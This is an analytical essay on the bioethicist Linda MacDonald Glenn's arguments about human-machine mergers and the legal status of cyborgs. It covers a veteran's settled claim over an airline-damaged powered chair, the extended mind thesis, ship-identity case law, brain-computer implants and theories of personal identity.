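# Linda MacDonald Glenn on human-machine mergers and the legal status of cyborgs

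## What does Glenn mean by a human-machine merger?

Linda MacDonald Glenn, an American lawyer and bioethicist, uses "human-machine merger" to mean the joining of a person with a device that does the work of a leg, a nerve or a part of the brain. American law separates persons, who hold rights, from property, which persons own, and Glenn argues that this division fails for such devices. Her best-known text on the subject is a short 2012 case study about an airline that damaged a disabled veteran's custom-built powered chair. She also writes about the legal status of machines that might one day deserve to count as people.

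Glenn came to these questions from legal practice. She worked as a trial attorney on patient advocacy, end-of-life decisions, reproductive rights and animal rights before returning to academia, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Linda MacDonald Glenn, J.D., LL.M*. She has a master's degree in law, focused on biomedical ethics, from McGill University in Montreal, as Bioethics Today's *Guest Blogger Linda Glenn* confirms. She then held an ethics fellowship at the American Medical Association. In February 2006 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to human technological enhancement, announced her as a fellow and listed her teaching posts in Vermont and Philadelphia (IEET, 2006). She later held posts at Albany Medical Center and California State University Monterey Bay.

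Glenn developed the idea of a merger in five texts. *Biotechnology at the Margins of Personhood* (2003), the published version of the thesis she finished at McGill in March 2002, introduced cyborgs as a legal problem and proposed degrees of legal status between property and personhood. In the printed version of a December 2007 lecture to the Terasem Movement, which promotes the extension of human life through technology, MacDonald-Glenn (2008) listed cyborgs, animals and fetuses as three areas in which the traditional idea of a person is under strain. A 2008 article in *NanoEthics*, written with her sister, the computer scientist Jeanann Boyce, and available online as IEET's *Nanotechnology and Human Performance*, added the use of very small devices to extend human abilities. Glenn then applied the idea to a real dispute, the veteran's claim, and described how she had argued it in *Case Study*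 (Glenn, 2012). Her handbook chapter *What Is a Person?* (2018) drew on the "extended mind", the thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that thinking can take place partly outside the head.

Over these sixteen years the word "merger" came to cover a great deal. In the thesis section on the merger of "biological and nonbiological systems", Glenn lists brain implants and a "liver chip" of human cells on silicon. In the case study she prefers the term "interactive prosthetics", meaning devices that respond to their user and perform a bodily function. Her examples are implants, transplants, pacemakers, nanotechnology, neural prosthetics, wearables and bioengineering. A transplanted kidney is not a machine, so this list already includes more than human-machine mergers. In a footnote she goes further and cites the smartphone as proof that people are becoming one with computers.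 By that standard most adults in rich countries have already merged with machines, and the word no longer distinguishes a group that the law might need to treat differently.

The 2008 article is just as broad about purpose. As Technology Law Source's *Nanotechnology* (2009) noted, the article's idea of enhancement ranges from possible cancer treatments to the repair of limbs, senses and brain function. So a merger in Glenn's sense may heal a patient or improve a healthy person.

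The cases nearest to her argument involve neuroprostheses, which are devices connected to the nervous system that restore, replace or add to a function. They include cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, and implants that let paralysed people work a computer. The veteran's chair is not a neuroprosthesis, since he steered it with controls outside his body.

### Persons, property and moral status

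A natural person is a human being who has legal rights and duties. A juridical person is a non-human entity that the law treats as having rights or duties. Corporations are a familiar example, and in the 2018 chapter Glenn adds labor unions, nursing homes, municipalities and ships. Courts create juridical persons through a legal fiction, a useful pretence that lets a company sue, or lets someone sue a ship. Legal personhood can be partial, so calling something a legal person doesn't specify which rights it has. A corporation may own property, as Glenn notes in the thesis, but it cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

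Property is whatever can be the object of a person's right. Glenn takes this distinction between persons and property from Roman law, which classed women, children, slaves and animals as property. An owner may sell, lend or throw away property, and the property has no claim against anyone. Glenn devotes much of her writing to the history of groups who went from being property to being persons, and she uses it to show that legislatures and courts have moved the boundary before.

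Moral personhood is separate from legal personhood. Glenn's 2018 chapter says an entity has moral status if others must take its well-being, needs and interests into account. Legal personhood depends only on what the relevant laws provide and does not require moral status. An entity can therefore have either one without the other. A shipping company is a legal person although it cannot suffer, while a dog can suffer but is still property in most places. So even a sound argument that a being deserves moral consideration may not give it standing in court unless someone changes the law or persuades a judge to interpret the law differently.

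Glenn does not always distinguish humans from persons. Early in the thesis she warns that she will sometimes use the terms interchangeably, because the law often defines persons without mentioning humans. Her account of the statutes also changes. In the 2007 lecture she said that no legislature had defined a person. In 2018 she cites a federal provision that refers to members of the species *Homo sapiens*, and objects that biologists cannot agree on what a species is. That objection has little force for an ordinary patient with an implant. Biologists argue about where one species ended and the next began over hundreds of thousands of years, but none of them doubts which species such a patient belongs to.

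### Three meanings of "cyborg"

Glenn defines a cyborg once, in a footnote to the thesis, as someone who relies on cybernetic mechanisms for survival and has merged or bonded with the device. Her examples fall into three groups, and some fit this definition better than others.

One example is a person with an external device. The 2012 case study uses the word "cyborg" only in its subtitle, "Or the Cyborgs Cometh", which can only refer to the client, whom Glenn calls Mr. Collins, and to people like him. He had no functional use of his legs or left arm and very little of his right. If he slipped in an ordinary wheelchair, he could end up in a position where he could not breathe, so he fits the footnote's test of survival fairly well, even though no part of the chair was inside him.

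Another is the person with an implant, such as Johnny Ray, the paralysed man whose story Glenn tells in the thesis. The electrodes in his brain had joined with his tissue as closely as any device could. But he used them to communicate and did not need them to stay alive, so on a strict reading of the footnote he would not qualify.

The remaining group consists of manufactured beings that contain human brain tissue, none of which exists. In the thesis, Glenn imagines soldiers that a "Shadow Government" builds in secret. Their bodies are more machine than organic tissue, and donated brain tissue runs their intellect through a neural interface. They can talk and make rational decisions. When they become outdated, the government makes them clean up toxic waste. Some escape, others revolt, and the government wants to destroy them as its property. The closest thing to a real precedent in the thesis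 is a robot at Northwestern University in 2001. Researchers there removed the brainstem and part of the spinal cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, kept the tissue alive in a cold salt solution and wired it to a small wheeled machine. Light sensors sent signals to the nerve cells, which sent back signals that moved the wheels.

These differences determine which legal question is worth asking. Mr. Collins and Johnny Ray were natural persons before they had their devices and remained so afterwards. No rule of American law that Glenn cites makes a human being's status depend on the equipment he uses. In their cases, it is uncertain whether the device should legally count as a mere possession and what a wrongdoer owes for damaging it.

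With the manufactured soldier, it is unclear whether the being itself is a person or property. It was never born, and it has an owner. Its human tissue might not make it a person in law. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a leukemia patient kept no property interest in the cells his doctors had taken from him and turned into a commercial cell line. Glenn asks in the thesis what would follow if the cells came from a brain. If a court applied the ruling to them, the donor would have no claim, and the maker could treat the result as a product. A judge who had to choose between person and property would probably start from property, and would then have to explain why something that reasons and asks for its freedom should be owned.

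Glenn tends to run these groups together. In the lecture, she introduces her third area of difficulty as "cyborg soldiers" and immediately describes it as the merger of man and machine, which would include everyone with a pacemaker. She also cites *Toy Biz v. United States* (2003) as a court decision on what it means to be human. In that case, a trade court held that certain action figures did not represent human beings because they had robotic or monstrous features. The importer wanted a lower tariff, and the decision concerns the classification of toys, so it would be a poor guide to the rights of a person with a prosthetic arm.

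The gap between the groups could in principle close if people replaced enough of their bodies with machine parts. In 2018, Glenn asked whether someone who did this might no longer be human, and whether the resulting entity would still be a legal person. But no patient has come near replacing that much of the body.

### Johnny Ray and the implants of 2026

In 1997, a brain-stem stroke left Ray, from Carrollton, Georgia, with locked-in syndrome. He was conscious and could think, but he could not speak or move anything except his eyes. A team affiliated with Emory University in Atlanta, led by Philip Kennedy and Roy Bakay, had obtained permission from the Food and Drug Administration in 1996 for two human tests. They implanted electrodes in Ray's brain inside small glass cones, treated with substances that encouraged nerve cells to grow in and make contact. He learned to move a cursor on a screen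 with his thoughts. *Implant Transmits Brain Signals Directly to Computer*, an Associated Press report in the New York Times in October 1998, describes him picking out messages such as hello and goodbye. The report gives his age as 53; the 63 in Glenn's thesis is probably an error by her or her source.

Glenn's hopeful account relies mainly on a magazine article by the journalist John Hockenberry. She writes that Ray began to regain facial movements and that the implant led his brain to form new pathways. She adds that more than one study had found similar results, but the note to that sentence leads back mainly to Kennedy and Bakay's own papers. An article in the regional publication Creative Loafing calls Ray the world's first cyborg but gives a less hopeful account. It reports that only three of Kennedy's six patients learned to spell at all, and that Ray, the fastest, managed three letters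 a minute. He died four years after the operation.

Right after Ray's story, Glenn asks how much living tissue it would take to make "such a cyborg" alive or conscious. Ray was already both before any surgery, so the question must be about the lamprey robot and the imaginary soldiers. The thesis moves from Ray to these other cases without marking the change.

A brain-computer interface of this kind records electrical activity in the brain and translates it into commands for a computer or another machine. Surgeons now place the electrodes in the cortex, on its surface or in a vein of the brain. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, had 21 people in its trials worldwide on January 28, 2026, according to a company post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. Most of them have paralysis, and they can type, browse the web and control devices. Seven people had the operation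 at one London hospital in the last three months of 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Another company, Synchron, had reported ten patients by November 2025. In China, about 120 people had carried an implant for over a month, according to Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, whose figure a trade site published in November (科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026)). These counts add up to roughly 150 people, but they have different dates and leave out several developers, so the world total is higher. Nearly all such implants are still experimental, but China's regulator approved the first invasive system for clinical use in March 2026, according to Chu (2026), *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. It reads brain signals to drive an air-powered glove that lets people with spinal cord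 injuries in the neck grasp things, and doctors had written twelve prescriptions for it by November. Leading developers elsewhere are moving from early feasibility studies to the pivotal trials required for approval, according to Alexander (2026), *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*.

That is slower than the forecast Glenn cited in her thesis. In 1999, the ethicist Ellen McGee and the computer scientist Gerald Maguire predicted that brain chips would be in regular military use within ten years and that information workers would adopt them within fifteen, to improve their memory and senses. The people counted above are patients whose implants restore some of what they lost to illness or injury. Many now live with the devices at home. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that the evidence on long-term safety is fragmented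 and comes from small groups of patients, some of whom appear in more than one study. The harms Tu lists from the published studies include the loss of functions that participants may have come to depend on. Someone who can write only through an implant can no longer write when it fails, much as Mr. Collins stopped running his own errands when the airline broke his chair.

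## If a device is damaged, has its user been injured?

The facts of the Collins case come from Glenn, who was one of Collins's two lawyers and changed the names of the client and the airline. Collins was a 63-year-old Vietnam veteran, six feet six inches tall, with a disability rating of 100 percent. Because he was injured in military service, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had supplied him with a powered chair designed for him. The chair weighed about 450 pounds, could recline to protect him when his blood pressure fell, and kept his legs from dragging along the ground. Glenn calls it a mobility assistance device, or MAD, to distinguish it from an ordinary wheelchair.

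In October 2009 Collins flew from Miami to San Juan, Puerto Rico, and the airline damaged his chair on the way. When the staff returned it, it no longer worked. They apologised, said someone must have dropped it and promised a prompt repair, which never came. Collins got a replacement from the VA on October 1, 2010. He spent the eleven months in between at home, mostly in bed, and developed pressure ulcers. Before the flight he had gone to the supermarket, pharmacy, post office and bank by himself. Now he paid local people to go for him, which added $300 to $400 a week to his expenses while he lived on a fixed disability income.

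Glenn writes that the airline's engineer examined the chair and condemned it in December 2010, two months after the replacement had arrived. She probably meant December 2009. If so, the airline knew within about two months that the chair was beyond repair, and it had good reason to expect that its passenger was still in bed.

The airline's claims adjuster at first refused to pay anything. She treated the matter as a baggage claim and offered a free round trip from Puerto Rico to the continental United States, which Collins declined. The airline accepted that its staff had been negligent, but disputed the damages and whether anyone could have foreseen them. It compared the incident to a car accident in which the owner is not in the car. It argued that the staff had harmed the device and not Collins, and that he had lost very little because the VA had replaced it. It offered $1,500, enough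 to pay for four or five weeks of errands.

The adjuster kept asking why Collins could not use a manual wheelchair, until his lawyers showed her a video of the differences. They also told her they were looking forward to testing a new theory of human-machine mergers in court. Glenn writes that the adjuster apparently thought they were "perhaps just insane enough" to go before a jury, and she then offered $20,000. Collins accepted, and the lawyers took a reduced fee.

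### The argument and the arithmetic

Glenn's theory of the case comes down to three steps:

1. The chair did the work of Collins's legs and of the muscles of his lower torso.
2. Whatever does the work of a person's body part is part of that person.
3. So the chair was part of Collins, and by harming it the airline harmed him.

The first step is close to true, although the chair did not do everything that legs do. The main difficulty is the claim that doing a body part's work is enough to make something part of a person. Glenn supports it by listing devices such as pacemakers and neural prosthetics, and by asking who Stephen Hawking would be without his assistive devices. The natural answer is that he would still be Stephen Hawking, but far less able to move and make himself understood. That would be a terrible loss, but it does not follow that he would have lost a part of himself.

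The case contains a counterexample. For eleven months, the people Collins hired did some of the work of his legs by walking to the shops for him. Nobody would call them parts of his body, or say that a driver who knocked one of them down had injured Collins.

Glenn could limit the claim to custom-built devices that their users depend on all day and cannot easily replace. That would exclude the hired helpers, taxis and most phones. But these features also support a more ordinary argument, that the harm was foreseeable. An airline that takes charge of a 450-pound custom chair from a man who cannot use his legs can foresee what will happen to him if it breaks the chair, so he can ask for compensation without claiming that the chair was part of him.

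Judging by the sums, this ordinary argument seems to have been enough. Paid help for eleven months, or about 48 weeks, comes to $14,400 at $300 a week and $19,200 at $400 a week, which would be between 72 and 96 percent of the settlement. Lawyers call compensation for such costs consequential damages, because it covers losses that follow from damage to a thing, beyond the cost of the thing itself.

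Even the airline's comparison with a car supports this. In *Everyday cyborgs*, the legal scholars Quigley and Ayihongbe (2018) cite English cases in which the owner of a damaged car could recover the cost of hiring another one, or the profits he lost while he had no car. The owner didn't have to be in the car when it was damaged. Collins's payments to his helpers are the same kind of expense.

The ulcers were bodily injuries, whatever object was broken. If negligence caused them by keeping Collins in bed for most of a year, the wrongdoer injured him. The airline could still have disputed causation, for example by blaming the VA for taking so long or asking why Collins had not found a temporary powered chair, a possibility that Glenn does not discuss. These disputes would arise whether or not the chair was part of his body.

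After the cost of the helpers, the settlement leaves between $800 and $5,600 for the ulcers, the pain and the eleven months in bed. That would be very little for someone to pay if she had come to believe that her company had, in effect, disabled a man's legs. The settlement looks more like payment for the errands and for avoiding a trial.

The case settled without a court ruling, so no other litigant can cite it as a precedent. Nor can anyone tell how much the theory influenced the adjuster, as opposed to the video, the bills or the prospect of a jury looking at a disabled veteran. Glenn and her co-counsel applied the theory only in a negotiation, so she overstates the result when she writes in her 2018 chapter, citing her own article, that it "has already been applied in one civil case scenario."

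### Does the extended mind include legs?

In the 2018 chapter, Glenn also gives the theory a philosophical basis it lacked in 2012 by placing it alongside the extended mind thesis, which Clark and Chalmers set out in a 1998 paper. They argued that a person and an outside object can interact so closely that they form one thinking system. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens on paper.

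Glenn observes that people have moved some of their mental work onto phones and laptops, which fits the thesis well. In her next sentence, however, she refers to a different theory, that personhood extends beyond the individual and applies to external prosthetics. Clark and Chalmers were writing about cognition, and Collins's chair did no thinking for him but carried him where he decided to go. Someone could accept the whole 1998 paper and still regard the chair as a vehicle.

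Clark and Chalmers suggest, near the end of their paper, that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. This is the passage most useful to Glenn, but it depends on those surroundings holding part of someone's mind. That condition holds for Otto, who would lose much of what he knows if someone burned his notebook, but not for Collins, who lost no knowledge on the flight.

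Glenn could reply that she is only drawing an analogy: if a notebook can count as memory because it does what memory does, a chair can count as legs because it does what legs do. The analogy has some appeal, but it assumes that performing the same function is enough, which is the claim in dispute. Clark and Chalmers asked for more even in Otto's case, stressing that he always has the notebook with him and trusts what he finds in it without checking. A chair that has to travel apart from its user on every flight is not always with him. Many philosophers also reject the thesis for notebooks, so it only weakly supports a claim about wheelchairs. It would be more useful to a patient whose device stores his words or helps him compose them.

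### Objects that count as part of the person

In battery cases, American law already treats some objects as part of a person. Battery is intentionally touching someone in a harmful or offensive way without permission, and the contact need not be with the body. Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician who worked for NASA, was standing in line at a buffet in a Houston hotel when the manager of the hotel's club snatched the plate from his hand, without touching him, and shouted that he could not eat there because of his race. Justice Greenhill, writing for the Texas Supreme Court in *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc.* (1967), held that taking the plate was a battery, and Fisher received the $900 that a jury had awarded him.

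Greenhill relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. It describes some things as so intimately connected with the body that people universally regard them as part of the person, such as clothing, a cane or anything a person is holding. Because a cane helps people walk, this passage supports Glenn better than anything she cited in 2012, when she relied on her own earlier articles and a 1922 decision about a rebuilt ship.

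Still, the rule would not have helped Collins. Battery requires intent, and the airline's staff had dropped his chair by accident. He was also not sitting in the chair or holding it at the time. The rule has a different purpose from Glenn's. It protects people from indignity, so a dinner plate can qualify even though it doesn't do the work of a body part. If an employee had angrily shoved the chair with Collins in it, Collins would probably have had a good battery claim without needing any theory of mergers.

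*Our Cyborg Future*, a 2014 Brookings paper by Benjamin Wittes and Jane Chong, describes Collins's case in its introduction without naming him, so it might look like a second case. Wittes and Chong describe a paralysed veteran who waits months for a new mobility device after an airline wrecks his old one, and who has "few rights beyond restitution for property damage". Their notes lead to Glenn's article. The limit on his rights was the airline's position while bargaining with him, though a reader could take it for settled law. Wittes and Chong report the offer of $1,500 but leave out the $20,000. Their conclusion is more careful, suggesting only that the liability rules for ordinary property could need reassessment when the property is an interactive prosthetic.

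A footnote in the same paper supports Glenn more than the retelling does. Under the Federal Employees' Compensation Act, which covers government workers hurt on the job, damage to a prosthetic device counts as an "injury". Workers get compensation for damaged eyeglasses and hearing aids only if the damage came with a personal injury that needed medical services. Congress has therefore adopted something like Glenn's conclusion for one group of people and one class of devices, but the definition it wrote may not cover a powered chair.

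Quigley and Ayihongbe consider the question in British law. They use "everyday cyborgs" to mean people with devices such as artificial hips, insulin pumps, pacemakers and bionic limbs. In a footnote citing Glenn's case, they say the term could conceivably include users of mobility devices. They report that three other scholars, Goold, Maslen and Auckland, think the answer depends on the device and the circumstances. On this view, a prosthesis that its owner has taken off is property, and breaking it is property damage. If someone breaks it while it is attached to and integrated with a living body, a court could treat the act as an assault or as negligent injury. Collins's chair would therefore have been property while it travelled apart from him.

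Treating the chair as part of Collins could even have hurt his claim. Quigley and Ayihongbe discuss *R v Bentham* (2005), in which a man had pushed out his jacket with his fingers to imitate a gun. The House of Lords held that he did not possess an imitation firearm, because nobody can possess something that is not separate from himself. If a court applied that reasoning to a chair that was part of Collins, he could not own it and would lose the ordinary property claim that best explains his settlement. A sensible court would avoid this result, but only by treating the chair as part of him for some purposes and as his property for others.

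Quigley and Ayihongbe's best argument for change is that compensation for property damage may not capture what a device does for the person who depends on it. The owner of a damaged object can recover the cost of repair or replacement and some consequential losses. Someone with a personal injury can recover for pain and suffering and for "loss of amenity", meaning the lost ability to do the things that make up a normal life. Quigley and Ayihongbe cite English guidelines that range from £1,950 for certain orthopaedic injuries to £322,060 for very severe brain damage.

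Because Collins had bills and ulcers to show, his case can obscure how much this matters. If relatives had run his errands for free and a nurse had prevented the ulcers, he would still have lost eleven months of going out by himself. Under property rules alone, that loss might be worth almost nothing, but it could be worth a great deal if damage to the chair is an injury to its user. Glenn's argument would change the outcome of this hypothetical case far more than it changed the outcome of Collins's.

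### What airlines owe for a broken wheelchair

The adjuster's first answer, that this was a baggage claim, was weak under the rules of the time. Airlines may cap what they pay for lost or damaged baggage on domestic flights, but section 382.131 of the federal aviation rules, which dates in its present form from 2008, exempts wheelchairs and other assistive devices from those caps. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Do baggage liability limits apply to mobility aids and other assistive devices?* bases compensation on the original purchase price. The official commentary on Corada's page of the same title adds that the section covers only domestic travel and that the Montreal Convention, a treaty, governs international trips. Puerto Rico is a US territory, so a flight there from Miami was almost certainly domestic unless it was part of a longer international journey.

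Glenn does not mention this rule. It would have resolved the point about baggage but not the dispute, because the VA had already replaced the chair and Collins was asking for compensation for having to live without one. Older official guidance in Corada's *Can the carrier limit the amount of money they pay me* comes a little closer to his problem. A passenger asks about a $3,000 repair to a $10,000 wheelchair when the baggage cap was $2,800. The answer is that the airline should pay the full $3,000, and the passenger may also be entitled to the cost of a loaner or rental chair.

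The U.S. Department of Transportation later described losses very like his in *Ensuring Safe Accommodations for Air Travelers with Disabilities Using Wheelchairs* (2024), a rule from the last weeks of the Biden administration. The department listed lost independence, personal injury and lost wages among the results of damaged chairs and unsafe assistance, and it classed the mishandling of wheelchairs as discrimination on the basis of disability. This treats a broken chair as a wrong against its user, as Glenn wanted, but the reasoning is based on the burden on the passenger and does not require the chair to be part of anyone's body.

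The rule also contained a rebuttable presumption of liability, which made an airline responsible for returning a wheelchair late or damaged unless it could prove otherwise. Five large airlines sued, arguing that parts of the rule went beyond the department's powers. Runway Girl Network's *U.S. DOT hits pause on four provisions in new wheelchair rule* (2025) recounts that the new Trump administration delayed enforcement twice. On September 30, 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) announced that it would not enforce four provisions, including the one on liability, while it reconsidered them. The rest of the rule stayed enforceable. The department has since extended the pause from December 31, 2026 to April 30, 2027, and describes the replacement rule as upcoming.

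During the pause, airlines must still repair or replace a device they damage, up to its original purchase price, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Despite DOT Rollbacks of Consumer Protections, Airline Wheelchair Damage is Still Covered*. The department gave a similar assurance to the journalist Eric Michael Garcia in November 2026. But in Garcia (2026), *Does Duffy want disabled people flying?*, Senator Tammy Duckworth, who lost both legs in the Iraq war, says that two airlines have broken her wheelchairs beyond use since the administration began to roll back the rules. Her experience cannot show that the rollback caused the damage, but it does show that the problem has persisted many years after Collins's case.

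The presumption would have made no difference to Collins, since his airline admitted its negligence. He needed a way to recover damages for what happened to him after the flight. *Urge Congress to Make Air Travel More Accessible* describes the Muscular Dystrophy Association's campaign for the Air Carrier Access Amendments Act, a bill that would let passengers sue an airline directly for injury or damage it is responsible for. A passenger in Collins's position could then bring one claim for both the broken chair and the ulcers, and a judge would not have to decide whether the chair was part of his body.

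## How much of a person can be replaced before the law sees someone else?

If a chair could be part of Collins, a person might eventually replace most of his body with such parts. In the case study, Glenn explores this possibility with the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle from the ancient historian Plutarch. The Athenians kept Theseus's ship for centuries and replaced its planks as they wore out. Once no original plank remained, was it still the same ship? Glenn asks how many parts of Collins could be replaced before he was no longer legally Collins, and whether that point might never come.

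Legal identity is the law's treatment of someone as the same holder of rights and duties over time. It determines who owns a house, who owes a debt and who is married to whom. If Collins legally became someone else, his bank could not collect his old debts from him, and the VA would have no reason to keep paying him benefits.

But he is an odd starting point for the puzzle because he still had his legs. Glenn's question is about future patients, whose artificial parts nobody could easily separate from them.

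### The steamer Jack-O-Lantern

Glenn finds a possible answer in *New Bedford Dry Dock Company v. Purdy*, a 1922 U.S. Supreme Court case about a ship, which is a juridical person. On her reading, the Court held that the ship kept its identity because its hull and skeleton remained intact. She suggests that, by analogy, a natural person could replace almost everything and stay the same person in law, as long as "a skeleton and shell" was left.

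The case was about a shipyard's bill. Blake Purdy had bought a car float, a barge more than 200 feet long that carried railway cars and had no engine or steering. (Glenn calls it an auto ferry.) He had it converted into a steamer with a dance hall, the Jack-O-Lantern. The New Bedford Dry Dock Company did the woodwork and then sued the vessel itself, as maritime law allows, claiming a lien, a right to payment out of the ship's value. A federal court could hear the claim only if the contract was maritime. The law then treated contracts to repair ships as maritime, but not contracts to build them, so the judges had to decide whether the yard had repaired an old vessel or built a new one.

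Glenn presents the question before the Supreme Court as whether "the identity of the vessel has continued, or has been extinguished". A district judge in Massachusetts wrote those words two years earlier. Morton (1920), in *The Jack-O-Lantern*, used them as his test and reached the opposite of Glenn's conclusion. He accepted that the car float's hull was substantially unchanged, but held that this was not enough and that the car float's identity was completely lost.

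The Supreme Court reversed his decision. Justice McReynolds repeated Morton's sentence only to describe the ruling he was overturning. He declined to rigidly define repair and new construction, and rejected the idea that a vessel's new use could distinguish them. He wrote that judges should resolve reasonable doubts in favor of admiralty jurisdiction. He quoted with approval an older opinion, which said that if builders work on a considerable part of an old hull and skeleton without breaking it up, the result is the old vessel rebuilt.

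McReynolds held that the district court had jurisdiction. Glenn's statement that the ship retained its identity is a fair inference from the passage McReynolds quoted, but he did not adopt identity as the test or call the ship a person. Federal judges still use the case for its original purpose. In *John Bludworth Shipyard, L.L.C. v. Captain Frank Bechtolt*, Southwick (2025) relied on it when a shipyard claimed liens for joining three barges into one dredging unit, and wrote that the 1922 Court was primarily concerned with jurisdiction.

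The facts also fit the Ship of Theseus badly. Workers took up the tracks and relaid the deck of the Jack-O-Lantern, but mostly they added an engine, steering gear and a large house on top. The nearest human equivalent is someone who keeps his whole body and gains new abilities. The decision mildly helps Glenn's argument about such a person, since McReynolds refused to treat the vessel as new merely because it had a new use.

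### Repaired ships and rebuilt ships

Glenn could have found better support in the older opinion itself. The passage comes from Hughes, in *United States v. The Grace Meade*, an 1876 decision about a tugboat's name. After a boiler explosion wrecked the tug Agnes on the James River in Virginia, her captain built another to the same model and gave it his late wife's maiden name, Grace Meade. About 1,200 feet of the old timber went into it, out of more than 30,000. The government tried to confiscate the new tug, claiming that he had unlawfully renamed an existing vessel.

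Hughes ruled for the captain, holding that the Grace Meade was a new vessel because the builders had taken up every old timber before setting it in place again. But he also wrote, just before the lines that McReynolds borrowed, that a ship remains the same in law even if repairs over the years have replaced all its old material.

Three years later, McFarland, a court-appointed commissioner in Pennsylvania, discussed Theseus's ship directly in *Hartupee v. The Coal Bluff No. 2*. He recalled the Athenians' dispute, then cited a series of maritime writers and agreed with them that a ship survives the gradual replacement of every plank. But the boat in this case had a completely new hull, fitted with the cabin and machinery of an old boat. He held that it was a new boat, so people with claims against the old one got nothing from its sale.

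These opinions allow more replacement than the rule Glenn proposes. Under them, a ship can keep its identity even if none of its skeleton or shell survives, as long as the work is gradual. It loses that identity when its owner abandons it or has it taken apart and builders then use the pieces in another ship.

Hughes said the two tugs were obviously different in fact, then asked separately whether they were the same in law. On the legal question, he said, courts favored continuity because of a policy of discouraging changes of name. He thought the reasons for the policy too obvious to state, but they presumably include the interests of creditors and registrars, who need to know which ship they are dealing with. Similar reasons apply to people, since nobody should be able to escape a mortgage or a prison sentence through surgery. This supports Glenn's conclusion better than any argument about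 hulls, and a judge could accept it without reading any cases about ships.

### Skeletons and brains

Read literally, Glenn's rule would put a man's identity in doubt if surgeons replaced all his bones with titanium and left his brain alone, because his skeleton would be gone. Yet he would remember his life, recognise his wife and still be married to her. If surgeons instead put another man's brain into Collins's body, the same rule would make the patient Collins, because the skeleton and shell would be intact, even though he would wake up with the other man's memories and ask for that man's family.

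Glenn could answer that the brain is to a person what the hull is to a ship. That is probably the best version of her analogy, but nothing in the ship cases supports choosing the brain. That choice depends on a theory of what makes someone the same person over time.

John Locke gave the classic psychological theory in a chapter added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He imagined a prince's consciousness, with all his memories, entering a cobbler's body. Locke thought the result would be the same person as the prince, though the same man as the cobbler. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning that it serves to assign actions and responsibility for them. Bodily theories instead hold that a person is a living human organism and lasts as long as that organism does.

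In ordinary cases the law is much closer to the bodily theories. Someone with advanced dementia may have lost nearly all the memories that Locke cared about, but she still owns her house, and a court may appoint a guardian to manage it for her. Her heirs cannot inherit it until she dies. Judges can reach this result without a theory, because memory and body are rarely separated completely.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two ways of replacing a person's brain. In one, a surgeon carries out a hundred operations, each time replacing a hundredth of the brain with an exact copy of that part. In the other, the surgeon removes all the parts before inserting any of the copies. Under Hughes's distinction between repair and rebuilding, the patient would be the same person in the first case and a new person in the second. Parfit doubted that such a small difference could decide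 whether the patient lived or died. He argued that continuity of memory, intention and character is what matters, and that there may be no further fact about whether the patient is "really" the same person.

Parfit may be right, but a probate judge can't leave the question open, because the judge must decide whether the heirs inherit. Legislators could pick a rule by convention, as admiralty judges did for ships, but a convention about people could be badly wrong. An article in Nautilus points out that if microchips cannot support consciousness, replacing the conscious parts of a brain with them would end someone's life as a conscious being. What remained might still talk and sign cheques. A ship has no experiences to lose, so Hughes never had to worry that gradual repair would destroy what it was meant to preserve.

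Glenn cites no rule, in the case study or her 2018 chapter, that ends a living human being's legal identity because parts have been replaced. Under older law, "civil death" did strip some living people of their legal rights, but because they had committed serious crimes or taken monastic vows.

The most relevant modern rule is probably the definition of death. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most American states follow in some form, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly ceased. A machine can take over a vital function without ending a person's legal life, as it does in patients with a total artificial heart. It is uncertain whether the same would be true of a wholly artificial brain, because the drafters were writing about patients on ventilators. If a court decided that the brain's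 functions had ceased, it would declare the patient dead and then have to decide separately what to do with the being that remained, a problem closer to Glenn's manufactured cyborgs than to Collins.

The 2018 chapter does not settle this. Glenn asks again whether people could replace so much of themselves that they "should have a different legal identity", then returns to her case against the division between persons and property. Even if she is right about that division, it doesn't answer the question, because the person before the replacements and the person after them could both be full legal persons, and a court may still need to know whether they are the same person.

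### A patient who lost her implant

Some patients have had brain implants put in and later removed, and researchers have asked them how this affected their sense of self. The best-known case comes from an Australian trial of a device that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. According to the Star-Telegram, the trial enrolled 15 patients who had between two and 12 seizures a month. Surgeons implanted electrodes that recorded brain activity, and a small computer searched the recordings for patterns that suggested a seizure was about to begin. One participant, Rita Leggett, had been having about three seizures a month, and the warnings let her prepare for them.

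Leggett came to think of the device as more than an alarm. In the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she said, "We became one." The article reports that the device had made her feel like an entirely new person, with a self she could trust for the first time. Then NeuroVista, which made the device, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed one participant over six years and described how she gained a stronger sense of agency and continuity with the implant. After its removal she reported lasting trauma, which they link to "agential discontinuity", a break in her sense of herself as someone who acts. They call it the first reported clinical case of its kind. They also make the much stronger claim that the company had created a new person, whose existence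 ended when the device was removed.

The interviews are good evidence of serious harm, but they don't support that claim if "new person" means a different individual. The woman who grieved for the device remembered her life both with it and before it. She could miss it only because she was the one who had had it. She was the same person throughout on Locke's theory, and obviously so on any bodily theory. Parfit could say that her character and confidence had changed, so the psychological connections between the stages of her life were weaker than usual. But people also call themselves new after a religious conversion or a divorce, and they still owe the debts they had before.

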